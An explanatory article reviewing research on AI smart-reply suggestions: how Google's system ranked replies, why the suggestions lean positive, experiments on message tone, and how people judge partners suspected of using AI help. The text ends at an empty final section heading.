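# How AI reply suggestions change the tone of conversations and how people judge each other

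## What smart replies are and why they lean positive

Smart replies are short, complete answers that an email or messaging program suggests and the user can send with one tap. Google launched them in its Inbox email app in 2015, and by 2019 they had spread to Android phones, Skype, LinkedIn, Facebook Messenger and Slack (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020, *AI as a moral crumple zone*). They save typing but put a company's wording into private conversations, and researchers at Cornell and Stanford have run experiments on the effects since 2018. People who use smart replies send somewhat more positive messages and come across as warmer, but anyone suspected of using them comes across as colder to their partner.

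Smart replies are a form of AI-mediated communication, which Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, define as communication between people in which a computational agent changes, extends or writes messages on someone's behalf. The definition excludes talking to Siri, because Siri does not stand in for another person, and the ranking of a Facebook feed. Software writes every word of a smart reply, but the sender keeps most of the control because they can pick a suggestion, edit it or ignore all of them. The recipient usually gets no sign that software was involved.

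Suppose a colleague writes, "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" Google's original system offered three answers: "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". This example comes from *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), a paper by the Google engineers who built the system. The list includes a refusal only because they wrote a rule to add one.

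### How the original system chose its replies

The software chose its suggestions from a list of permitted replies that the engineers had built in advance. They took the few million most frequent sentences from users' anonymized emails and merged those that differed only in minor details. Then they sorted the sentences by intent, such as thanking or declining, starting with about 100 intents and three to five hand-labelled examples of each. An algorithm applied those labels to similarly worded sentences and found more intents, and human raters checked the results. The engineers wanted to keep out bad grammar ("your the best!"), misplaced intimacy ("thanks hon!") and hostility ("Leave me alone"), and removing hostile replies necessarily makes the list a little more pleasant than the emails it came from.

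When an email came in, a small neural network first estimated whether the user was likely to answer it from a phone. Most messages failed this test, and the system offered suggestions for only about 11% of them. For those, a second network scored replies from the list. It was an LSTM, a design that reads text one word at a time, and it had learned from tens of millions of real emails and the answers people sent. Its score for a reply was the probability of that exact wording, built up word by word:

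P(reply | email) = P(word 1 | email) × P(word 2 | email, word 1) × P(word 3 | email, words 1 and 2) × …

Scoring every reply on the list this way would have taken too long, so the program built replies word by word, keeping only the most promising beginnings that still matched a reply on the list. When it kept 16 beginnings at a time, it found the highest-scoring reply on the list for 93% of messages.

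A system that ranks replies only by probability favors whatever people say most. According to HotHardware's *Google's Inbox Smart Reply Uses Machine Learning To Intelligently Respond*, an early version of Smart Reply offered "I love you" in nearly every situation. The engineers therefore lowered the scores of replies that would fit almost any email. The program then skipped any reply with the same intent as a higher-ranked one, so that users would not see three versions of "I'll be there".

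For the question about tomorrow's meeting, the ten best-scoring candidates were all acceptances, so removing duplicates could not produce a refusal. So if the top two suggestions included a clear yes and none of the top three was a no, the program ran the scoring again on negative replies alone and put the winner in third place. A similar rule added a yes when every suggestion was a refusal. Of the suggestions users chose, 20% came from the third slot, which usually held the reply that differed from the other two. When Kannan and colleagues switched off all the variety measures, the click rate fell by about 7.5%.

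The network needed correcting because of what Kannan and colleagues call its "strong tendency towards producing positive responses". They suggest that this reflects how people write email, since people may say yes more often than no and may prefer not to say no bluntly. A yes comes in a few stock wordings, but a considerate no tends to include an apology and a particular excuse. Each exact wording of a considerate no is therefore rare and, by the arithmetic above, would score poorly even if people declined quite often. Interviews in *I Can’t Reply with That*, a Microsoft study of email suggestions by Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021), are consistent with this. Participants said that they would not normally turn something down without giving a reason, and one-tap answers have little room for one.

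The engineers use "positive" to mean affirmative, as in a reply that starts with "Yes" or "Sure", while most later research uses it to describe emotional tone. The two meanings overlap, but "Sorry, I won't be able to join you" is a negative answer in friendly language. Requiring a negative answer among the suggestions therefore does not ensure a neutral tone.

A year later Google replaced the slow part of the system. In *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017) turned each email and listed reply into a vector, a row of numbers, and scored each pairing by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Because the list of replies was fixed, the system could compute the reply vectors in advance, and the finished version responded in about 1% of the time the old system took. Around 100 top candidates then went through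 the same steps as before to remove duplicates and balance yes and no replies.

At first the new method had a different fault, a liking for long and specific replies. For the question "Did you manage to print the document?" it produced "It's printed", "I have printed it" and "Yes, all done". The engineers added a bonus for common phrases:

final score = model score + α × log P(reply)

Here P(reply) is how likely the phrase is regardless of the email, and α sets the size of the bonus. Henderson and colleagues tuned α in live tests on users. The suggestions became "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't", and the click rate rose from 67% to 88% of the old system's. Further changes raised it to 104%. The researchers did not measure tone, but they judged the system by clicks, so any preference users had for cheerful replies could have influenced what it suggested.

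### How many messages are smart replies

People exaggerated Smart Reply's usage figures as they repeated them. Kannan and colleagues reported that the system assisted with 10% of the replies people sent from phones in Inbox, an app separate from Gmail. Kourim (2016), in *Smart Reply comes to Inbox by Gmail on the web*, gave the same number for mobile replies. By May 2017 the system assisted with 12% of mobile replies in Inbox, according to both Bullock (2017), in *Save time with Smart Reply in Gmail*, and Strope and Kurzweil (2017), in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*. Bullock was announcing that the feature would now come to Gmail's phone apps.

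*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), the main experimental paper in this field, cites that same announcement for a much larger claim, that smart replies made up 12% of all messages sent through Gmail in 2017, or about 6.7 billion emails a day. The 12% is a misreading, and the 6.7 billion, taken from a 2018 Mashable article, doesn't match it. You get 6.7 billion by assuming that Gmail sends a quarter of the world's 269 billion daily emails and that a tenth of those are smart replies; using 12% would give about 8 billion. The quarter is itself Gmail's share of email programs in use, which may differ from its share of emails sent.

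Hohenstein and Jung give a figure of 10% for Gmail as a whole, which they attribute to a 2018 press report. By then, the feature had been in Gmail for a year. Robertson and colleagues also give 10%, for all emails on services such as Outlook and Gmail, but they cite the 2016 Google paper, whose 10% covers only mobile replies in Inbox. All of these figures may include replies that were partly written by people, since users could edit a suggestion before sending it.

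### What has changed with language models

Google closed Inbox in 2019. Large language models now write many suggestions from scratch. In September 2024, Google began giving paying Gmail users replies that its Gemini model writes from the whole email thread, and Apple added suggested replies to its Mail app a month later. These can be much longer than "Sure, I'll be there", which makes smart replies harder to distinguish from drafted emails.

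*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of mobile email, divides writing help into two main types. Some tools, such as Google's Smart Reply, produce a short answer in place of the user's own writing, while others, such as Google's Smart Compose, finish sentences as the user types. The amount of text suggested at once affects how people work. In an earlier experiment by Fu and colleagues that *Content-Driven Local Response* draws on, suggestions of whole emails turned users into editors and helped them finish faster. With sentence suggestions, users felt more strongly that the writing was theirs and wrote more original content.

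When a model writes freely, engineers can't remove bad replies in advance, because there is no fixed list of replies. The model also isn't guaranteed to suggest a refusal unless someone builds that in. The measurements of tone below date from 2018 to 2021, before these products, so they cover only the older suggestions.

### How positive the suggestions are

Researchers usually measure tone with a sentiment score, a number for how positive or negative a text is. The tool VADER looks up words in a rated dictionary and applies some rules to produce a score from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Its scores are a rough measure of tone. For example, VADER rates "great" above "fantastic" and "outstanding". When Robertson and colleagues scored Outlook's suggestions with both VADER and another tool, Empath, the overall scores correlated at only 0.42.

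In a short 2018 conference paper on AI-supported messaging, Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung had crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, rate the sentiment of smart replies. They also asked users how the suggestions affected them. Robertson and colleagues give figures from a small study of Google's messaging app Allo, evidently this one, in which 43.8% of the suggestions were positive and 3.95% were negative. According to Hohenstein and colleagues' account of the 2018 work, users felt that smart replies often failed to capture what they wanted to say, and believed that the mere presence of suggestions influenced how they communicated. These were users' impressions, and later experiments tested whether messages really changed.

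A ratio of eleven positive suggestions to one negative does not by itself show a positivity bias, because human language also leans positive. Linguists have found for decades that people use pleasant words more often, and in greater variety, than unpleasant ones. In the strict sense, positivity bias means that suggestions are more positive than what people write themselves, so establishing it requires a comparison with human writing. Hohenstein and colleagues, however, do describe the 2018 result as more positive than normal conversation.

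Smart replies seem to lean positive more because of what the software selects than because of what users choose. Robertson and colleagues examined Microsoft's logs of over 8.3 million suggestions that Outlook showed to North American users in May and June 2019. The system drew on a curated list from the 20,000 most frequent responses at a large email provider. The suggestions it showed were shorter and more positive than the list as a whole. The ones users clicked were shorter and more positive still, but by a smaller margin. However, the list counts each distinct reply once, whereas people repeat the same few pleasantries in real email, which may explain some of the gap between the list and the suggestions shown.

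Users showed only a slight preference for positive suggestions. The correlation between a suggestion's positive VADER score and its click rate was 0.084, and Empath's scores did not correlate significantly with click rate. If Google's users were similar, tuning for clicks would have pushed its system only slightly toward positive replies.

People do not seem to mind the positive lean much, at least when asked in general terms. Robertson and colleagues interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company, and only one mentioned how many suggestions were positive, adding that it was not a bother. Participants were more troubled by cheerful suggestions that did not fit the situation, such as "that's great news" in reply to an email about a death.

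A follow-up experiment found more resistance. The researchers wrote 132 pairs of short emails and replies, taking most of the replies from suggestions in use at a major email provider, and varied who the email came from and whether it had a greeting and closing. They collected 9,504 ratings from 259 online judges. In one pair, the email promised to send some attachments later that day and the reply was "You are fantastic!" Judges were more willing to send such gushing replies unchanged than curt or confusing ones, but when they edited the gushing replies, they generally made them less positive. One judge called "amazing" "a little over the top". The researchers had picked these replies because they were effusive, so the experiment is evidence of how people react to them, not how often they appear.

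Robertson and colleagues also describe how a cheerful suggestion could sway someone's answer. Seeing "Yes, it was perfect" may encourage a white lie about a colleague's talk, and seeing "Yes, absolutely" may nudge someone into agreeing to work over the weekend.

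## Experiments on the tone of messages

Smart replies could make a conversation more cheerful in two ways. People can tap cheerful suggestions, and they might also type more cheerfully themselves because they have seen the suggestions or received some from their partner. Three experiments by researchers at Cornell and Stanford measured tone in live chats between strangers. They offer fair evidence that tapped replies shift the tone a little, but only weak and conflicting evidence that people type differently.

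### How the experiments worked

Hannah Mieczkowski, then a doctoral student at Stanford, ran the earliest of the three experiments in a lab and published it with colleagues in 2021. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, 35 pairs of strangers chatted in a Google messaging app. One person, the director, had to explain to the other how to arrange ten complex shapes in a particular order. In about half the pairs, the director had to use Google's smart replies. The other pairs didn't have them. Because these directors had no choice, the experiment can show how smart replies affect a conversation but not how often people would pick them.

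According to an unsigned summary of the paper on the website blu3mo, the team analyzed the chats as adjacency pairs. An adjacency pair is a message and the reply it calls for, such as the matcher's question "Is it the one that looks like a dancer?" and the director's "Yes." Smart replies mostly suit the second half of a pair. The software had no access to the shapes, so directors had to type the descriptions themselves and could use suggestions mainly to answer or acknowledge the matcher. Comparing replies with other replies makes sense because a typed description of a shape will nearly always be more neutral than "Sounds good!"

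In *Methodological Middle Spaces*, Aghajari, Baumer and colleagues (2023) point out that commercial apps make experiments realistic, but researchers cannot control what the apps suggest. Their solution was Moshi, a web chat program that lets researchers decide who sees suggestions and which ones. Hohenstein and colleagues used Moshi for both experiments in their 2023 paper.

For Study 1, the researchers recruited 219 pairs of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each pair had to agree on the top three changes Mechanical Turk could make to deal better with unfairly rejected work, a common complaint among these workers. The researchers randomly decided, separately for each person, whether to offer smart replies suggested by Google's model, so both partners, only one or neither could have them. Participants didn't know whether their partner had smart replies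 or which incoming messages came from them.

The researchers excluded one pair for exchanging too few messages and six more because smart replies made up over 75% of what they sent. That left 424 people, whose conversations averaged 6.8 minutes and 21 messages. Excluding pairs for heavy use of smart replies is a weakness, because it could only affect pairs who had the feature, so the remaining groups no longer differ purely by chance. But it removed only six pairs, and probably shrank any effect on tone.

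Study 2 had 291 pairs, and this time both partners got the same treatment: Google's replies, only positive replies, only negative replies or none. The positive and negative replies came from the list that crowdworkers had rated in the 2018 study. The positive ones included "I like it", and the negative ones included "I don't get it" and "No you are not". Moshi picked the positive and negative replies at random, whereas Google's model based its suggestions on the conversation. The researchers excluded 13 pairs for sending too few messages.

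In Study 2, people with smart replies were also told beforehand that artificial intelligence would suggest them, while the control group was told only about "a standard messaging system". Comparisons with the control group therefore cannot separate the effect of the replies from the effect of knowing about the AI.

### Whether messages became more positive

In Mieczkowski's preliminary analysis, directors with smart replies used more positive language than directors without them. The final result seems to have been modest. *Who Wrote this* (Wenker, 2022), a study of smart replies at work, quotes a lab experiment that matches this one as finding "marginally more positive emotion words" in messages that combined human and AI text. "Marginally" could mean that the difference was small or that it narrowly missed statistical significance. With fewer than 20 pairs per group, the experiment could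 reliably detect only a large difference. Mor Naaman, a Cornell Tech researcher who worked on all three experiments, presented the result more strongly in a talk, under the heading "Positivity shift confirmed" (Naaman, in *My AI must have been broken*).

In Study 1, smart replies made up 14.3% of sent messages on average, or one or two of the roughly ten messages a person typically sent. People who could use them sent 10.2% more messages per minute (P = 0.031). A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the smart replies had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. This increase is expected because tapping is quicker than typing, and it does not show that pairs reached agreement sooner. A partner's use of smart replies did not significantly speed up the other person.

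Messages from people who had smart replies available also scored 0.026 higher on VADER's scale from −1 to 1 (P = 0.042). This is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who had the suggestions but ignored them. The shift is small. VADER gives "I like it" a score of 0.36, so replacing one neutral message in ten with "I like it" would raise a person's average by 0.036, more than the whole effect. The estimate is also imprecise, since the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.051.

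In Study 2, the result is clearer for negative replies than for Google's replies. The table below gives Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group means in standard deviations.

| Comparison in Study 2 | Difference in sentiment | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Positive vs negative replies | Higher with positive replies, d = 0.352 | 0.007 |
| Google's vs negative replies | Higher with Google's replies, d = 0.323 | 0.018 |
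| Google's vs positive replies | Not significant | 0.61 |
| Google's vs no replies | Not significant | 0.58 |
| Positive vs no replies | Not reported | – |
| Negative vs no replies | Not reported | – |

A d of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen person from the positive group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the negative group about 60% of the time. So the content of the suggestions affects the tone of a conversation. Hohenstein and colleagues also take the gap between Google's replies and the negative ones as a sign of positivity bias in commercial apps. This is weak evidence, because neutral suggestions should also score higher than deliberately negative ones.

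Study 2 shows no significant difference in positivity between conversations with Google's smart replies and those with none, which is the comparison that tests whether the product makes conversations more positive. A modest difference is still possible. Judging by the precision of the other comparisons, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

Many readers will have heard a different account of this result, which comes from a preprint posted in February 2021. In it, Hohenstein and colleagues wrote that Google's replies and the positive ones made conversations more positive than either negative replies or none. They supported this with one test, t(127) = 2.75, P = 0.007, but the published paper reports those numbers for the comparison between positive and negative replies alone. The preprint therefore contained no separate VADER test showing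 that Google's replies made conversations more positive than having no suggested replies. It also gave the sample as 299 pairs instead of 291, yet the VADER results that appear in both versions are identical. The team seems to have corrected only its description of the results.

Some later accounts didn't reflect the correction. TechSpot, covering the published paper, reported that Google's replies made conversations more upbeat than having no smart replies did, and gave the preprint's figure of 299 pairs. In the talk quoted earlier, Naaman listed the 2023 paper as a second confirmation of the positivity shift, on a slide that combined Study 1's 219 pairs with Study 2's three kinds of replies.

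Wenker also ran an experiment, which supports the idea that people's replies follow the suggestions they see. In July 2022, 346 employees of two German companies answered twelve work emails by picking a suggestion or typing their own reply. A Google tool scored sentiment, also on a scale from −1 to 1. One group saw suggestions written by people, which averaged 0.36, and their replies averaged 0.47. A second group saw AI suggestions, which averaged 0.55, and their replies averaged 0.58. A third group saw the AI suggestions but had only a few seconds per email, and their replies averaged 0.64.

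Wenker attributes the gap to priming, in which the suggestions unconsciously influence what people decide to say. But participants accepted a suggestion 83% to 92% of the time, depending on the group, and people who pick from a more cheerful list will send more cheerful answers even if their thinking doesn't change. The experiment also had no group without suggestions, so it cannot show whether either list made answers more positive than they would otherwise have been.

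### Whether people typed differently

Researchers can separate the effect of tapping smart replies from changes in what people type by removing the smart replies and scoring only the typed text. According to the blu3mo summary of Mieczkowski's experiment, directors' messages became more positive overall, but the words they typed themselves did not change. This account is second-hand, though it fits with the small overall effect.

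In Study 1, the estimated effect of having smart replies available on the tone of messages fell from 0.026 to 0.019 when Hohenstein and colleagues left out messages sent by tapping a suggestion, and it was no longer significant (P = 0.18). They conclude that merely seeing suggestions did not change the tone of what people wrote, but the estimate is too imprecise to support that. Almost three quarters of the original effect remained, and the 95% confidence interval, from about −0.009 to 0.047, includes both no effect and an effect larger than the original estimate.

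Leaving out tapped messages can also distort the comparison. People may well use smart replies for short, friendly remarks they would otherwise have typed, such as "sounds good". If so, leaving out the taps removes these remarks from their messages but not from the control group's. The typed messages of people with smart replies would then look less positive than they should, which could hide a real change in how they write.

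Study 1 has stronger evidence that the more smart replies a partner sent, the more positive a person's own messages became (b = 0.178, P = 0.045). When the researchers left out that person's own smart replies, the estimate rose slightly, to 0.208 (P = 0.031). Both are instrumental-variable estimates, which use only the differences in smart-reply use caused by randomizing the feature's availability. People didn't know which incoming messages were smart replies, so they were presumably reacting to the friendlier wording.

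The coefficient of 0.208 compares a partner who sends only smart replies with one who sends none. At the average usage of 14.3%, the effect is about 0.03. One or two tapped messages would therefore have to change the tone of what the other person types about as much as having smart replies changes the tone of a person's own messages, including the tapped ones. That is possible, since a friendly message often gets a friendly answer, but it is a large effect for so few messages. The coefficient's confidence interval is also wide, from about 0.02 to 0.40.

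Study 2 does not support contagion. Once the researchers removed the smart replies, the sentiment of the remaining text barely differed among the four groups (P = 0.78). If receiving positive smart replies made people type more positively, pairs offered positive replies should have typed more positively than pairs offered negative ones. Study 1's estimates also imply that giving both partners Google's replies should raise sentiment by about 0.05, with roughly half of the increase coming from a person's own smart replies and half from the partner's. Study 2 gave both partners Google's replies and detected no significant rise.

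Differences between the experiments might explain the conflict. Randomly chosen replies often wouldn't have fit the conversation, and a cheerful remark that makes no sense is less likely to draw a cheerful answer. People in Study 2 also knew that AI was suggesting replies, so they may have taken their partner's enthusiasm less seriously. But neither explanation has been tested, and Study 1's result could be due to chance. Its four significant results on speed and sentiment have P values between 0.031 and 0.045. The simplest correction for running even two tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.025, which none of the four would meet. The team registered Study 1 in advance, which made it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterward, but a larger experiment needs to confirm the contagion finding before anyone can rely on it.

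### How well the scores capture tone

All of these results depend on software that scores words without understanding them. One of the positive replies in Study 2, "I can't agree more", shows how this can go wrong. VADER's published dictionary rates words from −4 to 4 and gives "agree" 1.5. When a negation such as "can't" comes just before a rated word, VADER multiplies the rating by −0.74:

1.5 × −0.74 = −1.11

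"More" strengthens only the words that follow it, so it changes nothing here. VADER then converts the total, x, to its scale from −1 to 1:

x / √(x² + 15) = −1.11 / √(1.23 + 15) ≈ −0.28

VADER therefore gives "I can't agree more", an enthusiastic agreement, a negative score. That is lower than the score of 0 for the negative reply "I don't get it", which has no words in VADER's dictionary, and only slightly higher than the score of about −0.30 for the flat contradiction "No you are not". Mistakes like this would make the positive replies in Study 2 look less positive than they were, so the real gap between the positive and negative groups may be larger than the reported one.

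Other errors could exaggerate the effect of smart replies. The pairs in Study 1 were discussing unfairly rejected work, and VADER counts words like "unfair" and "rejected" as negative even in a friendly, constructive message. A tapped "Okay" contains no such words, so sending it in place of a typed message about the problem would raise a person's average score even if the person were no warmer. VADER also scored each message separately, so a one-word smart reply may have counted as much as a long typed argument.

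The team's check with a second tool, LIWC, doesn't solve this problem. LIWC measures the percentage of words in various categories, and the researchers used its "affect" score, which combines positive and negative emotion words, so an angry message can score as high as a joyful one. Hohenstein and colleagues wrote in the preprint that LIWC confirmed all their VADER findings, but in the published paper they use it only to show that smart replies changed the amount of emotional language.

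Conversations with Google's smart replies or positive smart replies had more emotional language than conversations without smart replies (d = 0.272). Both versions of the paper report P < 0.001 for this difference, but the reported test, t(124) = 2.95, gives P ≈ 0.004. Negative smart replies lowered the affect score (d = 0.454), which makes sense if they resembled "I don't get it", a complaint with no emotional words.

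Human raters can recognize that "I can't agree more" is praise. According to Wenker, the lab experiment that matches Mieczkowski's measured tone with two research assistants as well as VADER and LIWC. In the 2023 paper, crowdworkers' ratings determined which replies went into the positive and negative sets, but the team measured the tone of the conversations only with software.

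## How people judge a partner who uses or seems to use AI replies

After the chats in Study 1, Hohenstein and colleagues asked participants to rate their partners. Participants rated partners who sent more smart replies as warmer and more cooperative, but they rated partners they suspected of sending smart replies as colder, less cooperative and more dominant. The first result comes from random assignment, while the second is only a correlation. Experiments that randomly vary what people believe about AI help do mostly find that people judge someone more harshly when they think AI helped, but those experiments used longer and more personal messages than "Sounds good".

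### The effect of a partner's actual use

Of the 424 participants, 361 completed the survey. To rate cooperation, they agreed or disagreed with seven statements, such as "we often criticize each other". To rate warmth, they scored from 1 to 7 how accurately 16 adjectives described their partner. The researchers turned these scores into a measure of affiliation, using a formula that appears in the preprint:

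affiliation = tender − unsympathetic + 0.707 × (friendly + not sly − sly − unsociable)

Each term is the average of two similar adjectives. The questionnaire arranges traits in a circle, with warmth along one axis and dominance along the other. The four traits in parentheses lie halfway between the axes, so they are weighted by 0.707, the cosine of 45°. Affiliation scores can range from about −14.5 to 14.5.

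Comparing partners who tapped often with partners who tapped rarely would not show what smart replies do to these ratings. People who tap a lot may be agreeable, bored or in a hurry, and any of these could affect how they come across. The researchers therefore used an instrumental-variable estimate, as they did for tone. It compares partners who got the feature by random assignment with partners who didn't, and divides the gap in their ratings by the gap in their use, which was zero without the feature and about 14.3% of messages with it:

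effect of use = difference in ratings ÷ difference in partner's use

The result was 15.66 for cooperation (P = 0.018) and 21.79 for affiliation (P = 0.007), with no detectable effect on dominance (P = 0.90). Like the coefficients for tone, these figures describe a partner who goes from sending no smart replies to sending nothing else, and hardly anyone in the data came close to that. For affiliation, the full increase is impossible for any partner who starts above about −7, since it would go past the top of the scale. Multiplying by realistic use gives more sensible figures:

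cooperation: 0.143 × 15.66 ≈ 2.2 points

affiliation: 0.143 × 21.79 ≈ 3.1 points

The paper doesn't give the range of the cooperation score. It is presumably 7 to 49, the sum of seven answers from 1 to 7, because an average of those answers could not rise by 15.66. If so, the gains are about 5% of the range for cooperation and 11% for affiliation. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 0.4 to 4.1 points for cooperation and 0.9 to 5.4 points for affiliation.

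This calculation assumes that the 14.3% average covers only people who had smart replies, although the paper doesn't specify this. If the average covered everyone, people with access would have used smart replies for nearly 29% of their messages. The axis of a usage graph in Hohenstein and colleagues' preprint stops at 20%, which suggests that the assumption is right.

The method also assumes that giving a partner smart replies affects ratings only through the smart replies the partner sends. Hohenstein and colleagues consider this plausible because raters didn't know who had the feature. But seeing suggestions might also change what a partner types, in which case part of the effect attributed to tapped replies would come from typed messages. Study 1's evidence on typed messages is too imprecise to rule this out. Even then, the gaps of about 2 and 3 points would still be valid estimates of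 the effect of giving a partner the feature.

The affiliation result is stronger than Study 1's findings on tone. The simplest correction for testing three ratings lowers the significance threshold to about 0.017. The affiliation result meets this threshold, but the cooperation result narrowly misses it. A slightly different statistical model in the preprint gave similar results (P = 0.012 for affiliation and 0.027 for cooperation).

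The reason smart replies helped is less clear. Hohenstein and colleagues point to the more positive language, but the average change in tone was tiny. People with smart replies also sent messages faster, and a partner who answers promptly may seem more engaged. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Why the penalty for suspected use is only a correlation

Participants also rated how often they thought their partner had used smart replies, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). These guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (r = 0.22), so actual use accounts for about 5% of the variation in suspicion. People are poor at spotting AI text in other settings too. In experiments that Naaman describes in his talk, 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI had written online profiles. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The AI profiles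 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are far weaker than current models.

The more smart replies people suspected their partner of sending, the less cooperative (t = −9.89) and warm (t = −6.90) they rated that partner. They also rated the partner as slightly more dominant (P = 0.026). All three links held after the researchers controlled for how many smart replies the partner actually sent.

That control doesn't show that suspicion caused the low ratings. Someone who sends curt or slightly irrelevant answers may seem both unfriendly and machine-like, even if they typed every word. Dislike could also have caused the suspicion. The researchers explained smart replies only after the chat, so participants may have looked back on an annoying conversation and decided that software was to blame.

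Hohenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the finding is correlational, but they conclude in their abstract that AI's bad reputation will "undermine these potential benefits if used overtly". Nobody in Study 1 used smart replies overtly, so supporting that conclusion requires experiments in which researchers control what people believe.

### Experiments that tell people AI was involved

Maurice Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues published an early set of such experiments in 2019. According to Naaman, participants judged the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from ten profiles, all written by people. One group believed that the hosts had written them. A second group was told that AI had written some, and a third was also shown labels marking which ones AI had supposedly written. The team had tested beforehand how machine-like each profile seemed.

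In the group without labels, suspicion was enough to reduce trust. Naaman calls this the "Replicant Effect", after the androids in *Blade Runner*. This is better evidence that suspicion itself does harm than Study 1's correlation, because the groups read the same kind of profiles but were told different things about them. However, the penalty seems to depend on participants contrasting AI-written profiles with human-written ones. They trusted the hosts about as much when they believed AI had written every profile as when they believed people had, according to the account in Diamond (2024), *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*.

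A more recent study suggests that the penalty also depends on what the message says. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to imagine planning a neighborhood fair with a friend called John. They then read a text from John, which for half of them carried the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". ChatGPT had in fact written all the messages. In the main experiment, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7:

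| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | < 0.001 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | < 0.001 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 | 0.40 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | 0.57 |

The drops are large, at about 0.9 standard deviations for thanks and 1.3 for apologies. Khadpe and colleagues argue that an AI label makes any message weaker evidence of the sender's character, so people infer less kindness from a kind message and less harshness from a harsh one.

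They measured this directly in a smaller experiment with 119 people, who rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to communicate as John did. The researchers combined the two answers:

evidence of warmth = warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating)

A score of 0.5 means that the message gives no information about whether John is warm or cold. With a label, the apology's score fell from 0.75 to 0.50, and the blame message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50.

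The evidence is much stronger for kind messages than for harsh ones. The rise for the blame message was not significant (P = 0.21), and neither were the small gains in warmth for bragging and blame in the main experiment. Still, the results make it unlikely that AI labels lower warmth equally for every message. The label lowered John's average competence rating from 4.70 to 4.09, and this drop did not differ significantly between types of message. When asked why John had used AI, most people said he needed help finding the words or gave practical reasons such as lack of time, and few took it as a sign of bad character.

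Larger experiments also found a penalty for using AI for personal messages. *Human 2.0* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026), a review of research on AI and well-being, describes six experiments in which a total of 3,935 participants read messages such as love letters, bereavement cards and apologies. Participants judged writers who had used AI as less warm, moral, competent and trustworthy. The penalty was smaller, but still present, when participants learned that a writer had used AI because they cared about getting the message right.

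People may react badly partly because the partner had help at all. In another experiment that Vannoy and colleagues review, people imagined a text from a friend who had written it alone, with AI or with another person's help. Both kinds of help made the friend seem to have put in less effort, with no difference between the two. In the six larger experiments, however, people reacted worse to AI help than to human help. AI help damaged an apology more when the AI had written all of it than when it had only translated it or corrected the grammar.

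Diamond found that AI labels had no significant effect on how people rated text messages, but this is weak evidence against a penalty. Only 26 people took part, most of them university students in science and technology. Each read 18 messages, including requests for advice, gossip and invitations, which were labeled as AI-assisted, labeled as unassisted, or left unlabeled. On scales from 0 to 10, messages labeled as AI-assisted scored 0.06 points lower for tone than those labeled as unassisted, and about 0.3 lower for clarity and for conveying the writer's intent. The confidence intervals allow for drops of about half a point in tone and 0.8 in the other two. Participants also rated only the messages, so they could have thought less of the senders without the ratings showing it.

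### Trust and blame when a conversation fails

Hohenstein and Jung found that smart replies increased trust, contrary to their expectations. They had 113 students chat with a partner who posed as a fellow participant but worked for the researchers. After five minutes of small talk, each pair had ten minutes to rank nine people for five places in a lifeboat. The partner followed a script, either agreeing, with phrases such as "Sounds good", or preventing any agreement, with phrases such as "That is wrong". Half the students used Google's Allo, which offered smart replies, and the others used WhatsApp, which did not.

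In the 98 conversations that Hohenstein and Jung analyzed, Allo users trusted their partner more than WhatsApp users did. Trust averaged 5.76 with Allo and 4.8 with WhatsApp after successful conversations (P = 0.03), and 3.04 and 1.92 after failed ones (P = 0.017). Allo users also blamed their partner less for failure, assigning them 64% of the responsibility, compared with 83.5% among WhatsApp users (P = 0.019). Hohenstein and Jung conclude that the AI acted as a "moral crumple zone". The term originally described people who take the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash, but here some of the blame fell on the software instead of a person.

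This experiment tests whether having smart replies yourself changes how you judge someone else. It doesn't show how people respond to receiving them, because the scripted partner never sent any of Allo's suggestions. Hohenstein and Jung propose that the suggestions may have put students in a trusting mood, since about a quarter of the suggested words expressed positive emotion, compared with 9% of the words in the conversations.

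Study 1 tested a similar idea with the same chat program for everyone, and it did not find the same benefit. People who had smart replies themselves rated their partners as less dominant, but not as significantly more cooperative (P = 0.66) or warmer (P = 0.72). Study 1 didn't measure trust, so this is not a direct contradiction, but it adds to the suspicion that some other difference between the apps explains the benefit. One possible explanation is that WhatsApp belongs to Facebook, which people trusted less than Google with personal information at the time. Hohenstein and Jung doubt this explanation because over half of WhatsApp's users in one survey did not know who owned it.

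A few unusual ratings could also account for the trust gap in successful conversations. Ratings from the 25 WhatsApp users varied about four times as much as those from the 25 Allo users (standard deviations of 2.08 and 0.52). The figures would be almost the same if 20 WhatsApp users had trusted their partner as much as Allo users did and the other five had given ratings of about 1.

The blame result has a different weakness. Students had to divide 100% of the responsibility for the outcome, but only Allo users could assign any to "AI". People tend to give a third option some share when it is offered, and after a failure, most of the blame that could shift to the AI was the partner's. Letting WhatsApp users blame the app would have made the comparison fairer.

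Mieczkowski's lab experiment had mixed results for social attraction, which is how much people like someone as a friend or companion. Khadpe and colleagues list the experiment among studies in which AI help made senders seem less warm, but they also cite Hohenstein and Jung, who found more trust. Mieczkowski's experiment was too small to settle the question.

### What could reconcile the findings

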